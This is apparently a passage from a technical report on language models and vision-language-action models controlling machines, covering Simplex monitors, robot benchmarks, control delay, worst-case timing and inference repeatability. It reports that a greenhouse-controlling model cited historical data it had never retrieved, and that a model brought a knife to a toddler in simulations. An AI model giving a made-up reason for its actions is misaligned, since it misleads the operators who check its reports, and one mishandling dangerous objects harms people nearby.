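An older approach, called Simplex, replaces the controller instead of correcting its commands. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s. Normally the machine is run by a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, with a simple, trusted controller in reserve. A monitor keeps checking whether the simple controller could still bring the machine to safety from its present state, and switches to the simple controller just before that becomes impossible. It switches back only when the machine is safe again by a comfortable margin.

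In the car, the trusted controller could be a short program that brakes at 5 m/s². From 25 m/s, the car needs 25² / (2 × 5) = 62.5 metres to stop. The car ahead, braking equally hard from 23 m/s, needs 52.9 metres. The minimum spacing is the 9.6-metre difference, plus the 1.25 metres the car travels during one 50-millisecond planning period, plus 9.5 metres of standstill spacing, which comes to 20.35 metres. The language model can stay in control at a spacing of 45 metres, but at 20 metres the monitor must already have switched to the trusted controller.

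The calculation depends on how hard the cars can brake. If rain limits both cars to 3 m/s², the difference in stopping distance rises from 9.6 to 16 metres, and a monitor that still assumes a dry road would act more than 6 metres too late. A real design would also allow for the time brakes take to build up pressure. The trusted controller can be very simple, but its designers have to know the physics of the worst case they want it to handle.

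Du and Chan describe a similar design called a predictive safety filter, which checks each proposed command against a certified backup controller and either accepts or corrects it. An important advantage of both Simplex and these filters is that their guarantees do not depend on how the complex controller works, so the same monitor could supervise a neural network, a language model or a badly written program.

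### A model that moves the machine itself

The rules in *SafeTap* are mostly about what a robot must not do. Writing rules for picking up a crumpled shirt is much harder. The program would need to recognise the shirt in any position and light, decide where to grip it, and respond as the cloth folds in unpredicted ways. This difficulty is the argument for using vision-language-action models (VLAs), which learn such skills from examples.

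In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* (2026), the designer of a test for humanoid robots describes the usual training method. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times, engineers train a model on the recordings, and the robot can do the task. The designer had expected that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require force sensors. The company Physical Intelligence did both with only cameras, by adding demonstrations.

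General language models that can interpret images are now competing with these specialised models. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared several ways of using GPT-6 Astra to control a two-armed robot. When the model worked directly from images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at the harder of two object-selection tests, while a classical control system succeeded in 30%. When the model had only a text description and had to choose from a menu of ready-made motions, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at the easier test. These results are a problem for the supervisory position because, for handling objects, a narrow interface that makes a model's influence easy to limit may also discard the information that makes the model useful. The direct approach cost about $5 per episode and needed adjustments to compensate for the model's slow responses.

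The best-known recent result comes from a trial of Google DeepMind's latest VLA, which Parada (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. Humanoid robots packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. They worked at plants in Hungary and Germany, picking metal brackets out of bulk bins and placing them in containers in the order the line needed them, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The VLA controlled the arms and hands directly, while a second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the overall job as a supervisor.

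Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robots made or how quickly they worked. A 96% success rate means one failure in every 25 attempts. That may be tolerable for brackets if the robot or a worker can pick up the part again, but a car that failed to brake that often would be unusable.

Success also varies widely with the task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report, compares Gemini Robotics 2.5 with an earlier model. The success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging cup, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* (2026) reports that the previous generation unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. A developer therefore cannot safely infer a model's reliability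 at one task from its success at a similar one.

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested general-purpose models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, on controlling a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised each task for five episodes and then faced ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. It could carry over only the notes and code it had written during practice. A model could therefore do part of the job by writing a program and then running it, so a high score would not clearly show that runtime control is better than written programs.

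Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one index, on which general language models now rank first and second, ahead of every model designed for robots. The company has tracked five of these benchmarks since January 2025. In August 2026, the best system could complete a quarter of their tasks in at least four out of five attempts, and by November that share had risen to 43%. However, most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are still slow.

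新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* (2026) reports on a simulated contest in which general models did better at following instructions and judging space, but a dedicated robot model did better at opening doors, pouring and similar work. One general model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly until the prompt included an instruction to use the handles. When the testers stopped telling a model how far each movement had missed its target, its success rate at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the time taken rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes.

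Direct control also creates safety problems that tests in text can miss. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models almost never did anything harmful when the situations were described in words, but they often misunderstood what was around them when they controlled a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this figure does not estimate how often it would happen in a home, but it shows that good answers in text are weak evidence of safe behaviour in a robot.

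A shield could enforce a rule against bringing knives to toddlers only if another component reliably recognised both, and the reason for using a learned model was that such a component is hard to write. Shields are much better suited to limits on speed, force and position, which ordinary sensors can measure. Rodríguez and Sánchez think their method could work with VLAs, but only with those that expose a discrete and interpretable set of actions.

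Du and Chan do not rule out putting a model inside the fast loop, but they name three requirements: a model quick enough for the control period, a fast certified filter around it, and a known bound on its errors. Speed is partly an engineering problem, and some VLAs already ease it by producing several motions at once. The lack of a known error bound also weakens the case for supervisors, but it matters more here because a wrong output goes to the motors rather than to a setting with narrow limits.

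The argument for VLAs is strong when a robot must handle varied objects, because handwritten programs rarely match them at this and the robot can often try again after a failure. The argument is weaker for following another car, where the measurements that matter are a distance and two speeds, a one-line rule handles them well, and the car may not get a second attempt.

### Direct control of slow machines

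When a machine needs a new command only every few minutes, a language model can issue the commands itself, without special hardware or a faster controller underneath. *Pre-Trained Large Language Models for Industrial Control* (2023) was an early test of this. GPT-4 controlled the heating and cooling of simulated offices, using numerical readings that software had turned into sentences.

Rasheed and colleagues used a small real greenhouse, an acrylic box measuring 50 by 50 by 60 centimetres with a live plant, a 100-watt heater and a fan. GPT-4o received the target temperature, the current temperature inside and the temperature outside. It replied with a heater setting between 0 and 1, an on/off command for the fan, and a short reason. In one version GPT-4o had only the prompt, while in others it could search a database of earlier runs or try out possible commands on a predictive model of the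 greenhouse.

All versions, including the one with only a prompt, followed the target temperature. The predictive models led to more varied heater settings but did not reliably reduce the error, and no version was best at both holding the temperature and saving energy. The clearest benefit was that the goal was easy to change. Rewriting the prompt to make low fan use the first priority reduced fan use without any code changes. Some controllers then cooled the greenhouse too slowly when the target fell, because the fan was their main means of cooling.

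In one failure, the greenhouse was at 28.4°C, the target was 31°C and the outside air was at 22.6°C. The model tried to look up an earlier run, but the query failed. The model still set the heater to 0.75 and switched on the fan, citing historical data it had never retrieved. Both commands were within their permitted ranges, so a simple range check would have passed them, even though the fan was blowing cool air into a box that needed to warm up. Rasheed and colleagues could spot the problem by comparing the model's stated reason with the record of its database queries, and software could make the same comparison before each command takes effect.

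Temperature changes slowly enough in such a box that a later command can usually undo a bad one. This makes direct control workable, but it also limits how far the result applies to faster machines. Du and Chan recommend direct control only rarely, for slow systems that can tolerate delay, and see it mainly as a way to test what a language model can do unaided. A greenhouse operator might still prefer it to a thermostat if the goals change often and are easier to describe in a sentence than to program.

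## Whether a model can answer within the control period

GPT-4o could control a small greenhouse because the temperature hardly changed while the model produced its answer. In a faster system, a command is out of date by the time it arrives. For example, a car that gets too close to the one ahead brakes to restore the right spacing, but if the command to stop braking comes late, it drops too far back. A late command to speed up then brings it too close again. Engineers can calculate how much delay a control loop can have before these swings start to grow.

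### How delay makes a loop unstable

When the car's speed oscillates slightly, the radar detects the oscillation and the controller reacts, which changes the car's speed again. The reaction is larger than the oscillation if the oscillation is slow, and smaller if it is fast. The crossover frequency is the frequency at which the two are the same size.

The reaction should oppose the oscillation. Every lag in the loop makes it arrive later, and once it has slipped by half a cycle it reinforces the oscillation. The phase margin is the further slip, at the crossover frequency, that the loop can take before this happens. Engineers express it as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full cycle. A pure delay uses up some of the margin:

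margin lost (radians) = crossover frequency (radians per second) × delay (seconds)

A loop with a crossover frequency of 10 radians per second (about 1.6 cycles per second) and a phase margin of 60 degrees (1.05 radians) stays stable with a delay of less than 1.05 / 10 = 0.105 seconds. A delay of 50 milliseconds reduces the margin by 0.5 radians, or 29 degrees, to 31 degrees. A delay of 243 milliseconds adds 139 degrees of phase lag, more than twice the margin, so the loop becomes unstable. If the crossover frequency were 0.01 radians per second, as it might be for a slow heating system, the same 60-degree margin would allow a delay of about 105 seconds.

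The cruise rule used in the earlier examples lies between these cases. Suppose that the car carries out every acceleration command perfectly. With both gains at 0.3 and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the loop multiplies a speed oscillation of frequency ω by

√(0.3² + (0.75ω)²) / ω²

where 0.75 is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.3. This equals 1 at about 0.83 radians per second. The phase margin there is 64 degrees, so the rule tolerates a total delay of about 1.35 seconds.

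A language model typically took 1.29 seconds per Atari move. That delay alone would leave the cruise rule with less than 3 degrees of phase margin. The car also holds each command until the next one arrives, which adds an effective delay of about half the interval between commands. At 1.29 seconds per command, the total delay exceeds the limit and the swings grow. A model that answered every 243 milliseconds would leave about 47 degrees, enough for ordinary following, although the lag of a real engine and brakes would reduce that margin.

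### Delay measured in metres

Besides affecting stability, a slow answer delays the car's reaction if the car ahead brakes suddenly. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car covers 38.7 metres in 1.29 seconds, 7.3 metres in 243 milliseconds and 1.5 metres in 50 milliseconds. The first of these times comes from a video game and the other two from a robot, so the distances only illustrate the scale.

If both cars travel at 30 m/s and brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by the distance the rear car travels before it also brakes. A delay of 1.29 seconds shrinks the gap by 38.7 metres. With a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the rear car starts 45 metres behind and stops 6.3 metres from the car in front. With the 0.8-second gap at the short end of the cruise-control standard, it starts only 24 metres behind and hits the car in front.

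In *SWIFT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how delay affects a complete driving model in simulation. In the usual test, which pauses the simulated traffic while the model computes, their model's driving score over 220 routes was 80.3 out of 100. When the traffic kept moving for a set time before each command took effect, the score fell to 75.6 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 50.2 with 500 milliseconds and 11.3 with one second. The share of routes completed successfully fell from 56% to under 1%. Results from simulators that wait for the model are therefore weak evidence of whether it could drive in traffic.

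*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested whether four general-purpose models could drive a Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones in a car park, while a safety driver kept a foot over the brake. Each model requested camera images and sent commands that specified a steering amount, a speed and a duration. The car followed the current command while the model worked on the next, and braked if the current one ran out first.

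The median time before a motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1. At 30 m/s, a car travels 147 metres in 4.9 seconds. In the car park, GPT-6 Astra requested at most 1.5 m/s, and the car still moved about 4 metres between the capture of an image and the command based on it. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, in just under five minutes, and no other model got halfway.

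Claude Fable 5.1 often let a command run out, so the car stood still until the next one. This avoided driving blind but slowed the steering, because the motor turned the wheel only when the car was rolling. A steering change took about 4 seconds from rest and 1.9 seconds when the car was already moving. On its best attempt, the model chose a turn 20 seconds after its last image, and the turn was much too gentle. Delay was only part of the problem. Eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first corner, where the models misread which side of a line of cones to drive on.

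### How long robot models take

A smaller language model may still be too slow to answer within the control period. In *LLMs for High-Frequency Decision-Making* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters took 1.65 to 2.49 seconds to choose flight commands, with longer prompts taking more time. A version trained for the task took 95 to 144 milliseconds.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are usually faster than general chat models. *Beyond LLM Serving* (Jung, Moon and colleagues, 2027) timed four of them on the RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, and the Jetson AGX Orin, a low-power computer that fits inside a robot. *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the RTX 4090 with the cheaper RTX 4060 by running π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, on both. The other models in the table are *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (Xiaomi Robotics, 2026), a robot model with 4.7 billion parameters,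 and *Commit2Drive* (2026), a VLA for driving.

| Model | Hardware | Time per answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four robot VLAs | Jetson AGX Orin | 304–2,603 ms | Jung and colleagues |
| Four robot VLAs | RTX 4090 | 117–396 ms | Jung and colleagues |
| π0.5 | RTX 4060 | 303 ms | Lu and colleagues |
| π0.5 | RTX 4090 | 80 ms | Lu and colleagues |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | RTX 4090 | 80 ms | Xiaomi Robotics |
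| Commit2Drive | RTX 4090 | 260 ms | *Commit2Drive* |

None of these models could produce a new answer for every 50-millisecond step of the cruise planner, so they are also too slow for the 10-millisecond brake commands and for the 33-millisecond period that Jung and colleagues give for robot tasks with a lot of physical contact.

Interpreting images can take longer than generating language. Commit2Drive spends 190 of its 260 milliseconds interpreting the camera images. Replacing the language-based decision with a simple rule reduced the total only to 217 milliseconds, so a faster text generator would have helped little.

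### Acting while the next answer is on its way

Designers can handle slow inference by making the model a supervisor, as described earlier. If they want the model to generate motions directly, they usually have it output an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands. Ordinary software then sends the commands to the motors, one per control period.

In synchronous inference, the robot carries out part of a chunk, stops, and waits for the next. Chen (2026), in *Same Path, Less Time*, expresses the wait as a number of control periods, or steps:

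delay in steps = ⌈inference time / control period⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. If the control period is 50 milliseconds, a model that takes 150 milliseconds causes a delay of 3 steps, and one that takes 151 milliseconds causes a delay of 4. With a 3-step delay, a robot that executes eight commands from each chunk stands still for 3 of every 11 steps.

A moving car cannot pause while the model computes its next commands. Asynchronous inference avoids this pause by requesting the next chunk of commands while the car is still executing the current one. If a chunk arrives 3 steps after its camera image was taken, its first 3 commands are out of date and the software skips them. The chunk must then cover the 8 steps before the next request and the 3 steps the model takes to answer it, so it needs at least 3 + 8 + 3 = 14 commands.

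Mistakes in this accounting can make a good plan fail. When Chen asynchronously ran a method that speeds up robot motion, successes fell from 45 of 50 attempts to 20. The sped-up commands covered less of the planned movement than the software assumed, and the shortfall built up from chunk to chunk. Commands that added up the planned movements correctly raised successes to 47.

Asynchronous inference makes the robot's motion smooth, but it helps less with sudden events than that smoothness suggests. With π0.5 on the RTX 4090, the model takes 80 milliseconds to answer, and at 30 commands per second the software can request a new chunk every 100 milliseconds. The robot can respond to a ball in 80 milliseconds if it appears just before a camera image, but takes 180 if it appears just after one, because the robot must wait for the next image. The average is 130 milliseconds, compared with 170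 for synchronous inference. On the slower RTX 4060, the asynchronous average is 470 milliseconds.

To shorten the reaction time, Lu and colleagues changed how a VLA generates a chunk. Many VLAs start from random numbers and refine the whole chunk over about ten rounds before the robot can move. The modified version completes the first command in one round and sends it while still refining the rest. On the RTX 4060, the change cut the wait for the first command from 400 to 129 milliseconds for another model, X-VLA. They also tested π0.5 on table tennis with a real robot arm. With synchronous inference, the arm failed to respond to incoming balls. The modified version returned them better than the other methods did.

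### The cost of old observations

Even when the robot never pauses, it acts on an old picture of its surroundings. Jung and colleagues define the staleness of an observation as

*s* = *t*(execute) − *t*(capture)

which is the time from taking the image to carrying out a command based on it. They ran 43,200 simulated episodes and varied how early the software requested the next chunk. Requesting it when half the current chunk remained, instead of a tenth, allowed the robot to run through its commands faster. Episodes took as little as about a quarter of the time, but success rates fell by up to 56 percentage points. The effect depended strongly on the model. On the RTX 4090, two of the models lost 15 to 20 points and the other two 31 to 49. Some of the loss may come from the faster motion itself, because the early requests and the shorter control periods went together.

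Attempts to make motion smoother can make a robot less responsive. Xiaomi Robotics starts each new chunk with the commands the robot will carry out while the model is computing, so that the old and new motions join up. But successive commands tend to be similar, and during training a model can learn to continue them instead of using the camera. Xiaomi Robotics therefore prevents the later commands in a chunk from drawing on the earlier ones.

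Another approach is to divide the model into a large, slow part and a small, fast one. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for a humanoid robot. The slow part is a vision-language model that interprets the scene and the instruction, and the fast part, called the action head, turns that interpretation into motions. The action head has its own small image encoder, so it can combine an old interpretation with a new image. Preparing the image takes 15 milliseconds and the action head takes 35, for a total of 50 regardless of the slow part's size.

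Ordinary training pairs each interpretation with an image from the same moment, so it would not prepare the action head for this mixture. Wang and colleagues therefore retrained the action head with interpretations of randomly chosen earlier images, up to the longest delay they had measured. They compared the versions on 50 simulated tasks, with 250 episodes for each version and model size. Their simulator kept running while the model computed, whereas the standard version pauses.

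| Size of slow part (parameters) | Time per answer, synchronous | Time per answer, split | Success, synchronous | Success, split without retraining | Success, split with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 103 ms | 50 ms | 64.5% | 61.8% | 65.5% |
| 2 billion | 132 ms | 50 ms | 66.4% | 65.5% | 69.1% |
| 4 billion | 183 ms | 50 ms | 63.6% | 62.3% | 69.5% |
| 8 billion | 243 ms | 50 ms | 62.7% | 62.7% | 65.9% |

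Splitting the model without retraining made it faster but did not improve its success rate. Retraining raised that rate by 3.2 to 7.2 percentage points. With 250 episodes, chance could easily change any of these figures by three points, so the consistent gain across all four sizes is better evidence than any single result.

On the real robot, the split system picked up and placed objects successfully in 23 of 24 trials, compared with 16 of 24 for the synchronous one. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the systems' different methods for joining successive chunks, so the trials do not show how much the faster response contributed. The objects also mostly stayed still until the robot touched them, which makes outdated observations less harmful than they would be in traffic.

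In *Acting While Understanding*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for another VLA, UniVLA. Splitting it let the server produce 35.6 actions per second, up from 3.4. On real robot arms, its success rate rose from 78.3% to 93.3% over six tasks with ten trials each. In simulation, its success rate fell slightly, from 95.2% to 93.8%. Another method they tested was faster still but succeeded in only 40% of the real-robot trials.

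The driving system SWIFT applies the same idea to traffic. A large video model updates its description of the scene once a second, and a small model plans the car's path ten times a second, using that description and the latest camera images. The description is between 1 and 1.9 seconds old when the small model uses it, so a split design still depends on getting current images to the fast model. When the researchers blocked the latest images without retraining the system, the driving score fell by 10.8 points and success in emergency-braking situations dropped from 88% to 62%.

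If the slow model's answer is a plan for the next several seconds, the software also needs rules for when to abandon it. In Qiu and Schotten's *Steins;Gate Drive* (2026), each plan comes with validity conditions, abort conditions and a fallback. A plan to overtake, for instance, might be valid only while the next lane stays clear. Fast software can check such a condition at every step, but this doesn't protect against a danger that the conditions leave out.

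### Median, tail and worst case

Most of the response times given so far are medians or averages. Half of all answers take longer than the median, so a median of 49 milliseconds would be poor evidence that a model can meet a 50-millisecond deadline. Engineers also look at the tail, the slowest few per cent of answers. The 99th percentile is the time within which 99% of answers arrive. The cruise planner runs 72,000 times an hour, so if its deadline equalled the 99th percentile, it would be late 720 times an hour.

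An average response time can hide a very slow response. *DriveMind* (2025) reports an average of 38.81 milliseconds per step for a simulated car, or about 25 commands a second. An ordinary step takes about 9 milliseconds, but roughly once in 100 steps the system calls a vision-language model that takes 2,975 milliseconds, and the average spreads that time over all 100 steps. If the control loop waited for the call, a car at 30 m/s would travel 89 metres without a new command.

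The slowest response times are also hard to measure with few samples. *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports the mean, median and 95th percentile response times for three models that help a simulated car recover from difficult situations. Each model answered only 20 requests, so each 95th percentile depends on the one or two slowest answers. Testing alone also cannot establish the upper limit that a hard real-time task needs, because the tests may not have included the slowest input.

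### Finding the worst case for a program

For a simple compiled program, engineers can calculate the worst-case execution time (WCET). An analysis tool divides the machine code into blocks that run from start to finish without branching, then uses a model of the processor to calculate the longest time each block could take. Where it cannot prove that a value is already in the processor's fast memory, it assumes a slow fetch. It also needs a maximum number of repetitions for every loop. It then finds the slowest path through the program, even if no test has followed that path.

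Suppose a cruise planner looks through at most 32 radar objects to find the car ahead and then applies the distance rule. If each object takes at most 200 processor cycles and everything else takes at most 600, the planner needs at most 32 × 200 + 600 = 7,000 cycles. At 200 million cycles a second, that is 35 microseconds, or 0.35% of a 10-millisecond control period. The system designer must still add the time the task may wait before it starts, as in the drone tests described earlier, and any slowdown from other programs that use the same memory.

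A language model writing such a program offline must therefore avoid constructs that have no fixed limit. A loop that repeats "until the error is below 0.001" may finish in three rounds on every test but never finish on some unusual input. If the program has not found an answer after, say, 20 rounds, it should stop and use a safe default. Functions that call themselves also need a maximum depth, and lists need a maximum length.

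The program should also reserve all its memory before it starts, because requesting more while running can take an unpredictable time. Garbage collection can also pause the program unpredictably while it reclaims memory, which makes the running time of Python programs hard to bound. The control task must not wait for a file, a network reply or another program that might delay it indefinitely.

These restrictions barely affect a cruise controller. They matter more for a program that must plan a route or solve an optimisation problem, since a fixed limit may stop the calculation before it reaches a good answer.

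### Why a language model is harder to bound

A language model that writes text repeats its calculation for each token, and nobody knows in advance how many tokens it will write. Jung and colleagues profiled OpenVLA, an older robot model that outputs each action as exactly seven tokens. A complete answer took 210 milliseconds on the RTX 4090, and each token after the first took about 23 milliseconds. At that pace, writing 100 tokens of reasoning before acting would add more than two seconds. Capping the number of tokens would limit the time, but it could cut off the answer before the command.

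Remote servers add delays that the car's designer does not control. A request may wait behind other customers' requests, and the provider may change the hardware or software. A mobile network can lose a message or drop out in a tunnel. Even a long record of fast replies therefore does not guarantee that the next one will arrive in time.

A model of fixed size running on the machine's own computer avoids most of these problems. If it always processes the same number of image pixels and outputs the same number of commands, it performs nearly the same calculation each time. With SWIFT's small model and large video model on separate graphics processors, the small model averaged 109.9 milliseconds per decision over 200 decisions, with a standard deviation of 2.9 milliseconds. The large model averaged 941.5 milliseconds per update over eight updates, and the slowest took 945. Such steady times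 make planning much easier, but they can still be too long. SWIFT's small model is meant to produce a decision every 100 milliseconds, and its average time is about 10 milliseconds over that target.

These figures are measurements and do not prove a worst-case execution time (WCET). Graphics processors change speed to save power or avoid overheating, and manufacturers generally publish too little about how the chips schedule work internally for a standard WCET analysis. In robot computers such as the Jetson, the main processor and the graphics processor also share memory, so other programs can slow the model down.

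Jung and colleagues allowed for uncertain response times by recording the slowest response in each episode, averaging these times and multiplying by 1.5. This is a sensible margin for an experiment, but the average is lower than some of the delays that occurred, and the extra 50% is not guaranteed to cover every future delay. Engineers can analyse a very small network, however, like any other short program. The motor controller described earlier, for example, has only 92 adjustable numbers.

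With the Simplex design described earlier, engineers also don't need to know the longest the model could take to answer. In every control period, a short compiled program checks whether a new chunk has arrived. If not, it continues with the old chunk, and when that runs out or becomes too old, it hands over to the trusted controller. Engineers can calculate a WCET for both the check and the trusted controller, so the brakes always receive a command on time. The Toyota used a basic version of this arrangement, braking when a command ran out.

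Choosing the age limit is then a safety decision. At 30 m/s, a one-second limit lets the car travel 30 metres on an old plan. A 100-millisecond limit reduces that to 3 metres, but control would pass to the backup whenever a model like Commit2Drive took its usual 260 milliseconds.

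## Whether a model's output can be made repeatable

A language model that answers in time may still answer differently when it receives the same input again. For a cruise controller, this matters most after a failure. If the car braked too late on a wet road, engineers will want to replay the recorded radar readings and camera images through the controller to reproduce the mistake. They will also want to know that a fix has removed it, and that the car did not pass an earlier test by luck. This is much easier if the controller is deterministic, meaning that the same input and starting state always give the same output.

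A language model's answers vary for four main reasons: random sampling, rounding that depends on how busy the server is, changes of model version, and sensitivity to small changes in the input. Engineers can remove the first three, but a deterministic model can still give very different answers to slightly different inputs.

### Random sampling and changing models

Sampling is the easiest cause to remove. A model gives every token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

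*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, *p*ᵢ is its probability, *T* is the temperature, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Suppose a model must choose between "brake", with a score of 2, and "hold", with a score of 1. It picks "brake" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 62% at 2, and 88% at 0.5. At 0.1 it picks "hold" about once in 22,000 draws, but a planner that runs 72,000 times an hour would still pick it about three times an hour if the scores stayed the same.

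At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score. Developers who want to keep some randomness can fix the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, so that it produces the same draws again. SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, accepts a seed with each request. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang calculates the random part of each choice from that seed, so that other users' requests cannot change it.

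Fixing the seed does not keep the model's input the same. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that the software may assemble a different prompt from its memory or search results, or a live database may return something new. To replay a car's decision, engineers therefore need a log of everything that reached the model, including the exact images.

The model itself may also change, because a provider can update it without changing its name, or retire it and send its requests to a newer model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) leaves Gemini 3.5 Flash out of its results because requests for it were already going to Gemini 3.6 Flash at the time of testing. A carmaker can avoid this by storing the model's weights and running the model on its own hardware.

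### Why temperature zero is not enough

With the temperature at zero and the weights fixed, the same prompt can still produce different answers. The cause is rounding. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a fixed number of leading digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives this example:

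(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

The number 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. The computer keeps about 16 digits, so adding 0.1 to 1e20 changes nothing, and subtracting 1e20 then leaves zero. If the subtraction happens first, adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

A model calculates its scores by adding up long lists of numbers. How the graphics processor divides this work depends on the batch, the group of requests it processes together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. When the row is alone, two parts of the chip each add half of it, giving (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). When three more rows arrive with it, each part has enough work to add whole rows, giving ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*.

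Suppose the chip keeps only three significant digits, and the numbers are 1000, 4, 4 and 4. When the row is processed alone, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, 4 + 4 makes 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. In the larger batch, the chip adds each 4 to 1000 separately and rounds back to 1000 each time, so the result is 1000.

Suppose this sum is the score for "brake", and "hold" scores 1000 in both cases. When the request runs alone, "brake" scores higher and is chosen. In the larger batch the two tokens tie, and SGLang takes whichever comes first in the vocabulary, which may be "hold". Another customer's requests can therefore change the command even though the model and its input stay the same.

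Thinking Machines Lab showed that the operations language models use normally combine partial sums in a fixed order. A common explanation for varying outputs, that the parallel parts of the chip finish in an unpredictable order, is therefore mostly wrong for these models. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gave identical results. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would thus give the same answers, but no user controls what the other users send.

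Thinking Machines Lab tested repeatability by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

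Processing a text in a batch instead of alone can change a model's output, but only when the two best-scoring tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 next-token choices by a small model when it processed each text alone and in batches of 32. The chosen token changed 62 times (0.19%). Every change occurred where the two best scores were within 0.05 of each other, which was the case for 4.3% of the choices. Running each text alone a second time changed nothing.

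In a long answer, one changed token can change everything after it, because the model chooses each token based on the earlier ones. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests alone and then again on a busy server. The two versions often agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they usually had almost nothing in common. A model that controls a robot with commands of a few tokens each has fewer chances to diverge, and it receives a new image before the next command, but a changed token in a command still produces a different movement.

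Rounding also affects repeatability at temperatures above zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities in four models on NVIDIA and Huawei chips. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, and by similar amounts in all the models. Even with a fixed seed, a busy server may therefore select a different token, because the same random draw can fall on the other side of a shifted boundary between tokens.

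### What bit-for-bit repeatability costs

Supporters of runtime control rightly point out that nothing in the network's arithmetic is random. If engineers fix the weights, the hardware, the number format and the kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip), the same input can give the same output down to the last bit.

On a shared server, the kernels must also be batch-invariant, meaning that the answer to one request does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. In the example with four numbers, a batch-invariant kernel would always compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*), even when another order would be faster. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to such kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

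SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program for running models, now offer deterministic modes based on this idea, but these modes do not always make output repeatable. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested both programs while changing the batch, the way the software divided a long prompt, and its reuse of earlier calculations. Most of the deterministic configurations gave identical results every time with Llama3.1-8B, but all four configurations produced mismatches in every type of test with Gemma3-4B.

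Qin and colleagues then built their own engine and used proof-checking tools to show that none of these changes can affect a model's scores. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons, across seven models. The proof still relies on the compiler that produces the final code for the chip. It also covers only repeatability, so a system that always gives the same wrong answer, or never finishes, counts as deterministic under their definition.

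Repeatability costs speed because the chip can no longer choose the fastest way to divide each sum. Several newer methods reduce this cost:

- Gond and colleagues let the server write a draft at full speed, then recalculate a fixed number of tokens at a time in a fixed order. If a token differs, the server goes back and continues from the corrected one. Only requests that need repeatability pay for the check.
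- Zhao and colleagues fill up every batch with dummy entries to the same size while the model is writing, so the standard kernels always add in the same order. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the size and layout of the batch.
- Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and that the trouble comes from switching between them. Their software chooses the kernels' settings for the expected traffic in advance and then keeps them fixed.

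| Method | Measured cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early batch-invariant kernels, after one improvement | 42 seconds for 1,000 answers, up from 26 | Thinking Machines Lab |
| SGLang's deterministic mode in 2025 | 34% slower on average | LMSYS |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, tested again in January 2026 | 24–36% fewer tokens per second | Gond and colleagues |
| The same mode when one request in 11 needs it | 415 tokens per second, down from 931 | Gond and colleagues |
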